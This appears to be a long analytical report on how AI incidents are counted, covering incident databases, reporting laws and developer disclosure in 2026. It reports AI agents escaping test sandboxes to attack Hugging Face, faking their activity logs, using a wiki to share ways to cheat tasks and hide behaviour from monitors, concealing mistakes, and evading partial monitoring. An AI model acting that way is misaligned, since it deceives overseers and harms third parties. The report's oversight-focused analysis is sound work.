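| Collection | Total in spring 2026 | Position in November 2026 |
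|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents | Highest incident number 1,828 |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | About 18,935 incidents and hazards together |

The November figures come from the front pages of the AI Incident Database and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Incident numbers are only serial numbers, so the database's exact total may differ slightly.

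The MIT AI Incident Tracker, sometimes cited beside these two, classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database and collects none itself. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model sorts 1,600 of the database's entries by type of risk, cause and severity. Because the tracker relies on those entries, a rise in its counts cannot confirm a rise in the database.

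### Why one total is six times the other

The definitions would lead us to expect the opposite, because the AI Incident Database counts near harms as incidents and the OECD does not.

Part of the explanation is that the monitor's software scans more news than volunteers read, across many countries and languages. But the software also counts some events more than once. It adds articles to an event for four days, so a later article is likely to become a separate entry. Journalists often return to a serious case months or years later, when a court hears it or a regulator acts.

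The software also includes composite stories, which describe a pattern rather than a particular event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the monitor for 2025 that matched a question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. After they removed duplicates and composites, three separate cases remained. If the same proportion held across the whole monitor, its 9,218 incidents would fall to about 360, far fewer than the database holds. Chatbot deaths attract unusually many follow-up stories, so the overall reduction is probably much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

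Some entries are hard to regard as events. The hazards the monitor listed on 10 November 2026 included a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. In other entries, the label contradicts the summary. The summary of a warning by the Hyderabad police describes AI-assisted attacks "resulting in significant financial fraud", yet the software labelled the event a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred. The monitor also gives each event the label that most articles about it receive, so whether an event counts as an incident or a hazard can depend on how newspapers wrote about it.

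Human editing avoids many of these errors but undercounts in another way. The AI Incident Database sometimes records a cluster of harms as one incident. Its incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam in which prosecutors say a ring used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. A victim survey could count each victim separately.

Neither total therefore counts harmed people, or even harmful events, the way a death register counts deaths. The two collections also draw on many of the same news stories, so their agreement on a trend is weaker evidence than it looks.

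### What editors and reporters notice

Between May and July 2026, the editors of the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents. At least 15 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated videos around the country's election prompted the editor to search the local press and work backwards. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A similar search of another small country's newspapers might find as many incidents, just as pathologists who perform more autopsies may find more suicides.

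Most countries are never searched this way, and such a search would still miss some kinds of harm. Around half of reported incidents involve systems that generate images, voices or video, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A deepfake advertisement is public, and the person it impersonates has good reason to denounce it, whereas a biased hiring tool gives a rejected applicant no visible evidence of the bias. Of the 148 incidents from that summer, 27 were scams or impersonations and 25 were influence operations, while only five concerned jobs, pricing or profiling.

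Harms that embarrass the victim can still appear in the counts once an institution becomes involved. The same batch contained 12 incidents of synthetic sexual imagery or abuse. Of the first eight, three came from schools and at least three from criminal cases. Victims who told neither a teacher nor the police are missing from the count.

Mengesha and colleagues also describe a middle group of harms that people notice and record but that often stall before publication. Discrimination claims may take years to go through the courts, and governments may suppress terrorism cases for national security reasons. Academic surveys find other harms that no newspaper has covered.

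The databases also rarely include incidents inside AI companies. In every year that the MIT project has classified, at most a few percent of incidents occurred before the system's release. Firms test their most capable models in that period, often with fewer safeguards, so the share is probably low because people outside the companies seldom see these incidents.

Even when an incident is recorded, the record may contain little that would help an investigator. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and written reasoning because reporting is voluntary. The AI Incident Database tried to fill such gaps by recording official responses from developers and deployers, an idea it took from cybersecurity. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which analysed 962 of the database's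 incidents, found that it received very few.

Classifying the incidents also requires judgement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Rising counts and late entries

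Booth (2026) reported in *Time* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 figure by October. Some of that growth may reflect wider use of AI and more press coverage. According to the OECD, incidents have recently fallen as a share of all AI news. Its analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), therefore treats entries in the OECD's incident monitor as evidence about media coverage.

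The database also keeps adding old incidents. The summer 2026 batch included a wrongful arrest from June 2021, which police in Maryland allegedly based on a facial recognition lead. These additions raise the totals for past years, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its figures may differ from the database's latest ones for that reason. The count for the most recent year is the least complete, which hides part of any recent increase.

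Counting AI incidents by date of entry, as ONS counts deaths by date of registration, would keep past totals stable, but the counts would mostly reflect how much work the editors had done. The OECD's dates can also be misleading. For example, according to the summary of an entry dated 9 November 2026, schools in South Korea caught pupils cheating with smart glasses in 2023.

### Who must report to the authorities

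Legal reporting duties could in principle capture incidents that journalists miss, because the duties fall on firms that hold the logs. The table lists the main ones. The American laws define a "frontier" developer as a company that has trained a model with a very large amount of computing power, which in California means more than 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
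|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems, to national regulators | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
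| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state's financial regulator | The same four kinds | 72 hours |

Article 55 only requires a developer to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply. A developer that has not signed it must still report, but may argue about what counts as undue delay. Under Article 73, organisations that use a high-risk system may also have to report when they cannot contact its supplier.

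Not all of these rules are in force yet. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Article 73 was originally due to apply from the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

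Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. The only federal measure is a bill, H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, which does not oblige anyone to report anything. McGregor describes it as an attempt to define the full range of terms, from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents and misuse, and to create a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary measures.

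### What the public can see

The public would learn little from these reports even if every firm complied. In Europe, reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has a mandate to combine or publish them. In California, the report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can submit reports too, but the law exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley.

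Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page gives the usual interval as three months. These summaries are confidential as well, so a worrying event that falls short of the legal definition of an incident could appear in one without being included in any public count.

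From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report to the legislature and governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first total from any of these laws could therefore appear as early as January 2027. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the events fell outside the definition, or that firms failed to report them. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

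### How a definition empties a count

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the wording of one definition decides what all three states can learn. It covers:

- unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars of damage;
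- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The theft of even the most capable model's weights would not have to be reported unless somebody was hurt. But under the European Code of Practice, the developer would have to report the same theft as a cybersecurity breach within five days.

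A case in July 2026 tested the American definition. OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills when the agents broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and stopped it, according to KQED. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the category for deception could apply.

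*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) checks the incident against each of the law's conditions. The agents had evaded restrictions, but it was uncertain whether that amounted to deceiving OpenAI. The test was designed to measure hacking, though apparently not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because a limited breach falls far short of mass injury. The paper concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. At the August hearing, a state official said the event "did not meet the threshold". Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

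Later that month investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which considerably strengthens the case for deception. But this emerged only because OpenAI had disclosed the breach and let the investigators in. Arnold and Llerena object to the definition on this ground, because a firm often cannot know whether an event meets the conditions until someone has investigated it, and reports are supposed to prompt the investigation.

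An event that is neither a security breach nor a measurable harm has even less chance of being counted. Suppose that an agent in a developer's own offices keeps working for an hour after an engineer tells it to stop. It hides nothing, damages nothing and contacts no outside system. It fits no American category because it involves no injury or deception, and the European rules do not cover it because it causes no serious harm. It might qualify for the public databases as a near harm or a hazard, but only if someone published it. The scope filter, one of the six, would exclude it from every official count, so those counts would not rise however many such events occurred.

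Harm to the public can also fall outside the definitions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* estimates that 35% of incidents in the AI Incident Database involve systems the EU would class as high-risk, and another 3% involve prohibited uses. By those figures, Article 73 does not cover the systems in about six in ten incidents, and many of the rest would not be serious enough to report. The percentages are rough because a language model assigned the categories, and most models in the MIT pilot classified EU risk levels poorly before the researchers rewrote their instructions.

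There are reasons to define incidents narrowly. A regulator that received every chatbot error could miss the dangerous ones, and firms have less reason to resist a duty that seldom applies. Arnold and Llerena propose brief notices for a wide range of incidents and detailed reports for a few. California may move in that direction. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, includes among the remaining tasks making sure that the state receives enough information on serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans in September 2026, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives the rogue AI incidents as the reason. In November, the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)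 announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### No official statistic

No government publishes a general statistic of AI incidents comparable to its mortality data. A death register covers a whole population, applies one classification and produces a public yearly total. American state laws apply to only a handful of developers, and the European rules, which cover many more kinds of system, do not produce a public total. Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that most AI systems in use around the world were outside any incident reporting scheme. Australia plans an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reports, according to a November entry in the OECD's monitor.

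McGregor thinks governments have been slow to collect data on AI incidents partly because records of harm are politically contentious, since they can help people who sue AI companies. Data on security flaws is easier to gather because governments and firms have shared it for decades. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and to label the data as covering only those. If they do, their first totals will give little information about discrimination, bad medical advice or distress, and readers who overlook the label may take the low numbers as a sign that these harms are rare.

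The closest official equivalent covers vehicles. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver-assistance systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which publishes the data. A crash happens at a specific time and place and usually leaves visible damage. Police, insurers or other drivers may also have their own records of it, so a company that failed to report one would risk being found out.

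## Do AI developers conceal or reclassify incidents?

When an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, police and insurers have no record of it. The developer holds the logs and decides what to call the event and whether to publish it. In 2026 OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about an incident that its staff knew about. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also reclassified an earlier incident. But many of the missing incidents were probably unknown to the developers themselves.

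### Reasons not to write it down

McGregor argues that companies are in the best position to catalogue AI incidents and have strong reasons not to. An incident record documents harm, which anyone suing for wrongful injury under tort law must prove. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits awaiting the result. McGregor expects courts to likewise treat AI systems as products that can be defective.

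In such a lawsuit, the claimant's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents through legal discovery. A frank account of what went wrong, and why, would help engineers prevent a repeat, but it would also help the claimant. The company therefore has a reason not to record incidents, as well as not to disclose them. If nobody writes an incident up, a court or regulator that later orders the company to hand over its files may find little in them.

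Many firms collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. Firms can use these for some of the same purposes as incident records without mentioning harm, much as a certifier can use a vague heading to register a doubtful death without mentioning suicide. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the firm's liability. That could make products safer, but it would not add to a public count of incidents.

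McGregor infers all this from incentives and does not document any firm suppressing a record. Regulation and reputation can also give firms reasons to conceal incidents. By early September 2026, California's attorney general was reportedly investigating OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and 15 states had demanded that the company preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI was also launching Astra, despite its own researchers' warning that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Another story about agents evading control would have been unwelcome, but that does not prove that OpenAI hid an incident.

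### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Then, for about two months around May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used it as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on their tasks and get round the company's restrictions. Reported counts of their edits or posts range from more than 15,000 to about 18,000.

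The wiki's moderators noticed the pages and began deleting them in June. The public learned where the pages came from only because two outsiders searched the open web in late August for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, points out that the pair had no tip-off and were not auditing OpenAI's systems. With colleagues, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

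Nightingale published its report on 4 September, the day Reuters broke the story, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes two kinds of evidence that the company already knew. Nightingale found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, and inferred that employees had found the posts and shut the agents down. Any shutdown cannot have happened before June, because the agents were still posting when the moderators began deleting pages. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet.

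OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. In The Next Web's version of the denial, a spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. Neither version addresses the allegation, which was about executives keeping employees quiet. A company can investigate an event thoroughly and still tell its staff not to talk about it. However, the allegation rests on anonymous sources, and a company may have ordinary reasons to restrict discussion of an unfinished investigation. OpenAI did not say in its public statement what it had known or when.

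OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions, and as similar to cases it had already shared. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events. The Next Web qualifies that second claim by noting that OpenAI had signed the European code of practice, but agrees that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of the code's categories.

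Stan criticised OpenAI for publishing categories of risk, such as Astra's occasional attempts to evade oversight, while withholding particular instances. OpenAI largely conceded the point. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, it said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models". A statement that a model sometimes evades oversight gives no date or victim, so no database can count it as an event, and the owner of an affected website learns nothing from it.

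On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had told a regulator but not the public. If it arrived later, the exposure may have prompted OpenAI to file it.

After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said that the company refused to answer. If OpenAI knew about the wiki at the time, its refusal is the clearest sign that it deliberately withheld it. But Ryan did not accuse OpenAI of giving a false answer.

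OpenAI accepts that it did not disclose the incident and has not disputed that it knew about it, which is strong evidence that it deliberately stayed silent towards the public for weeks. Its reason is less certain. It may have feared a second scandal, or sincerely regarded the posts as one more research finding.

### How the label affected disclosure

OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach differently. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of AI agents' misconduct, reconstruct the dates:

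| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents in an internal software repository |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices problematic behaviour, but the company does not respond adequately |
| 4 July | The repository breaks down under the activity; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board there |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
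| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion with its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |

OpenAI disclosed the connection a day after making it. The company said it had followed its usual procedure for a security incident, whereas it saw the wiki posts as misalignment. The Next Web accepts that this distinction is real, because Hugging Face's systems had been breached. OpenAI also had less to gain from silence, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit.

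The distinction became less clear in September, when OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had initially understood the breach mainly as a security issue but had since learned that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The breach and the wiki posts were therefore both cases of misalignment, and in both the agents had used a shared site as a message board for cheating. OpenAI had a disclosure procedure for security incidents but none for misalignment, so how it labelled an incident largely determined what the public learned.

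A suicide recorded as an accident still appears in a published table, under another cause of death. There was no public table of misalignment incidents, so an event classified as one disappeared from public view. The classification may have been accurate, but it resulted in under-reporting.

OpenAI has since named some of these events "agent spam", which *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes as posts by the company's agents on other people's websites that may alter information there and need cleaning up. A separate category makes such events easier to count, but the name describes only the nuisance to the website. The DseWiki posts included advice on hiding behaviour from human monitors, which a reader would not guess from a count of agent spam.

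Anthropic also changed its account of an event and published the change itself. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had reached real systems during three hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model), partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation.

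In its assessment of 9 September, which covered a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Anthropic changed its account of why the models had acted, but not of which models had acted. A researcher counting alignment failures from the company's reports might have found none in July and four in September, though only one event was new.

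The correction made Anthropic's models look worse, so the company's first explanation may have been an honest mistake, like a coroner's open verdict that later evidence overturns. But a convenient first explanation still lowers the incident count until someone checks it, and often only the developer can.

The models' own explanations are poor evidence for such a check. In follow-up experiments, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told no outside observer would see its answers. Teenagers showed a similar pattern when asked about stigmatised behaviour, although the cause may be quite different in a model.

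### What the developers had not found

Lemieux and Abouzeid regard undercounting as a structural feature of AI incident records. Some of their examples are undercounts that companies disclosed themselves.

In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's published cases, monitors checked only 20% of samples, the recorded attempts at tasks from which the model learns. In one case, a model called GPT-5.6 Sol used the summaries that carry information between stages of a long task to instruct itself to conceal mistakes. The monitor caught this six weeks later.

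A monitor with 20% coverage can miss far less than 80% of the types of misbehaviour that occur. If it checks samples at random and recognises every case that it reads, the chance of catching at least one of *k* occurrences is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.8ᵏ

If monitors read a random fifth of the samples, the chance that they read at least one instance of a behaviour is 20% if it occurs once, 67% if it occurs five times and 99% if it occurs twenty times. Partial monitoring can therefore reveal repeated behaviour while missing most one-off events. If that fifth contains 10 cases, the best estimate of the total is 50, though the true total would probably be higher because monitors overlook some of what they read.

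Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts found three of the four hacking-test incidents. That is a miss rate of at least 25%, since the later review may have missed some too, but it is based on very few cases. Anthropic's retrospective monitoring also does not cover all internal use of its models. In one internal experiment, agents sharing a notebook stopped working on part of their assignment, and staff noticed only after three days because the usual performance measures looked normal.

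Victims can also miss a great deal. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the passwords and other secrets that the company later recovered by repeating the attacker's decoding.

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found further activity without access to any developer's files. It examined the records of urlquery.net, a public service for checking web pages, and identified three attempts between 25 May and 21 June to exploit flaws in data providers' websites. One target was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. All three attempts failed. Transluce linked two of them to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, which is weaker evidence than a company's own logs.

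Transluce also found similar behaviour on 6 March, and possibly in November 2025. Lemieux and Abouzeid write that this moved the earliest known activity from May to March, two months before any disclosed incident. That depends on which behaviour one counts, because the cases OpenAI released on 16 September included two occasions, in October and January, when models uploaded files to public hosting sites without asking the user (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

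The October case also shows how long a developer can take to notice an incident. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If that timing is exact, OpenAI did not notice the October upload until mid-March at the earliest, at least four and a half months later.

OpenAI has said it will need months to review its agents' logs, which run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes). By 25 September it had notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents had affected them, and it was still finding more. It started with cases where agents might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service. Milder incidents will therefore be recorded later, if at all.

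### Knowing without a usable record

Evidence of an incident can disappear without anyone hiding it, even when some of the developer's staff know about the problem. The OpenAI team noticed problems in late May, but the rest of the company did not act on what the team knew. When engineers rebuilt the repository in July, they also erased the agents' messages, apparently as a side effect of the repair.

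METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face breach was similarly limited because OpenAI set the terms. The three investigators had a few days at OpenAI's offices and could examine roughly the week of the attack. A separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week, was outside their remit. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal added that such groups depend on the companies for future access, which gives them a reason not to press too hard.

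Training can also make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it rarer. Developers often monitor agents by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which penalising a model for writing down bad intentions taught it to hide them while continuing to misbehave. Anthropic found that grading written reasoning during training had "substantially damaged" its ability to monitor one line of models.

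A company that trained its models this way could report fewer incidents each year in good faith while the true number stayed the same. Criminal penalties for attempted suicide create a similar uncertainty, because they may discourage the act or only the reporting of it. With AI models, however, researchers can test which happened by experiment.

### A report that included the uneventful runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 tests of models' hacking ability between 25 and 28 July. On 4 August it reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those tests. These included inventing identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do.

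The institute also reported the 112 uneventful runs, so readers can calculate a rate. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of all runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 6 |
| Other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting the total number of runs also makes concealment harder. A company can leave an incident off a list without saying anything false, and readers will not notice. But an organisation that accounts for all 122 runs could hide a bad run only by describing it as clean.

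The rate applies only to those tests. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it stressed that the public does not use the models this way. Some prompts also contained errors, though these did not fully explain the behaviour. At least one of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in at most nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. When Anthropic recreated the situations behind its own incidents, the same model acted harmfully in about 80% of runs.

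The institute had some reason to be embarrassed, since its own tests had reached members of the public, but it still published within a week of the last run. However, it does not sell AI models, so a frank report exposes it to less risk of the product liability claims that McGregor describes.

### Are developers becoming more open?

Much of the public evidence against AI developers comes from the developers themselves. Lemieux and Abouzeid group the incidents they studied into 16 entries, and 12 of these rely at least partly on a developer's own account. They included only cases with a published first-hand source, which favours incidents that companies chose to reveal. It also means that the record would contain very little without voluntary disclosure.

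| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models upload files to public sites | October 2025 and January 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents post on DseWiki | About two months, around May and June 2026 | 4 September | Nightingale and Reuters |
| OpenAI model uses a leaked access key | 15 May | 16 September | OpenAI |
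| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 10–12 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Claude models reach real systems in hacking tests | Before 30 July | Three cases on 30 July; the fourth by 9 September | Anthropic |

OpenAI's report of 20 July, on an internal model designed to work alone for long periods, is one of the better examples of openness. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company admitted that it had seen unwanted behaviour during limited internal use, which its existing evaluations had not captured. The next day, OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. A verification engineer's post, *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, calls the two July reports "unusually candid". The first is stronger evidence of willingness to disclose, because no outside victim had already announced the problem.

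Disclosures increased during the summer of 2026. Every case in the table became public between 16 July and 16 September, but the incidents go back to October 2025, so a chart by date of disclosure would make them look like a sudden outbreak. OpenAI warns that its reports do not indicate how often misalignment occurs.

The increase also followed outside pressure. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework the day after Nightingale's report and published it 11 days later, together with the six cases. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, argued that voluntary disclosure has limits and that legislators should extend reporting laws to cover such events.

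Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, who place it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Time limit for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed limit |

These limits are much shorter than the four months between OpenAI's leaked-key incident and its publication. But they can start only once someone notices a case, so they would not have shortened the months before anyone spotted the October upload. Security and legal obligations can also delay the details, although OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends.

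The framework probably would not have brought the wiki incident to light much sooner. OpenAI says the slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, and the wiki belonged to a third party. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership, but staff said the pressure to keep quiet about the wiki incident came from executives. For now, OpenAI decides which of its own cases to publish, though it says it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

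## Do users and victims conceal AI harms out of shame or fear?

Developers can leave incidents out of their reports, but they never learn of many AI errors. These happen when a student, lawyer or office worker relies on a chatbot, and that person may be the only one who knows AI was involved. If the user keeps quiet, anyone who finds the mistake will probably blame carelessness. The error is then misclassified, like a suicide that a certifier records as an accident, and no AI incident database will include it.

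### Students and their peers

In surveys, the share of students who say they use AI ranges from about 40% to 80%. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas suspected that some students were ashamed to say yes. For *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a conference in April 2026, they asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, while about 90% said the average student did.

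This technique, called indirect questioning, assumes that people who hide their own behaviour will describe it more honestly when they attribute it to others. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas put the true figure close to 90%, but accepted that nobody could be sure without seeing what students do on their computers.

The gap between students' reports of their own AI use and their estimates of their peers' use could arise even if every student told the truth. If 60% of students use AI, a well-informed student who never uses it should still say that the average student does. This explanation depends on the question being about "the average student", as The Hechinger Report describes it. The answers on frequency are harder to explain this way, because the median estimate for peers was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for oneself was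 zero to one. But students may be honestly overestimating their peers' AI use, as they do with drinking, since an open chatbot window is easier to notice than its absence.

The researchers then showed the gap to 98 other undergraduates and asked them to explain it. According to the University of Chicago, the students mostly pointed to shame and worry about seeming incompetent. One thought students feared expulsion, and another thought a small, visible group of users made the habit look universal. The students found shame a believable explanation, but they were guessing about other people's motives.

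### Two list experiments

A list experiment asks people only how many statements on a list are true, which hides their individual answers without making them guess about their peers. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024), 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university answered questions about cheating with ChatGPT. The university fails students in the subject for a first offence and can expel them for repeat offences.

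Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, ran a larger list experiment in July 2026. Their 2,500 respondents were American, British and Canadian workers on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published margins of error.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | List estimate | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
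|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese students: had cheated using ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% | 14 (0.3 to 27.7) |
| Vietnamese students: intended to cheat using ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% | −1 (−15 to 13) |
| Prolific workers: had used AI to help complete a study | 11.3% | 14.2% | 3 (−2 to 8) |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, and only barely. The Vietnamese students seem to have hidden past cheating but not plans to cheat. This suggests fear of punishment more than shame, since a university can hardly punish an intention, while shame should affect both answers. However, the margins of error are so wide that the contrast between the two rows could be due to chance.

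The list method also gave an impossible cheating rate of about −10% for newly enrolled women. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33% of women in later years of study had cheated, 43 points more than the newly enrolled women. Negative estimates can arise by chance when groups are small, so the study's comparisons between men and women or between years need caution.

Sehgal and colleagues found no clear sign that anonymity made workers more willing to admit using AI. Their statement covered any AI help, including help a study allowed, so many workers had little to hide. The Vietnamese statement used the word "cheated", which implies a broken rule and a moral failing. The two experiments also differ in country, year and population, so comparing them cannot show that the threat of punishment caused the larger gap in Vietnam.

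### What the chat logs recorded

Sehgal and colleagues also obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to the workers' study records. Most studies of sensitive behaviour lack a second source like this. Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once.

About 63% of the workers in the survey also used ChatGPT weekly. If they used it on studies at the same rate as the 408 (68.4%), 43% of the whole survey sample would have done so (0.63 × 0.684), three times the list estimate. That looks like large-scale concealment, even from an anonymous survey.

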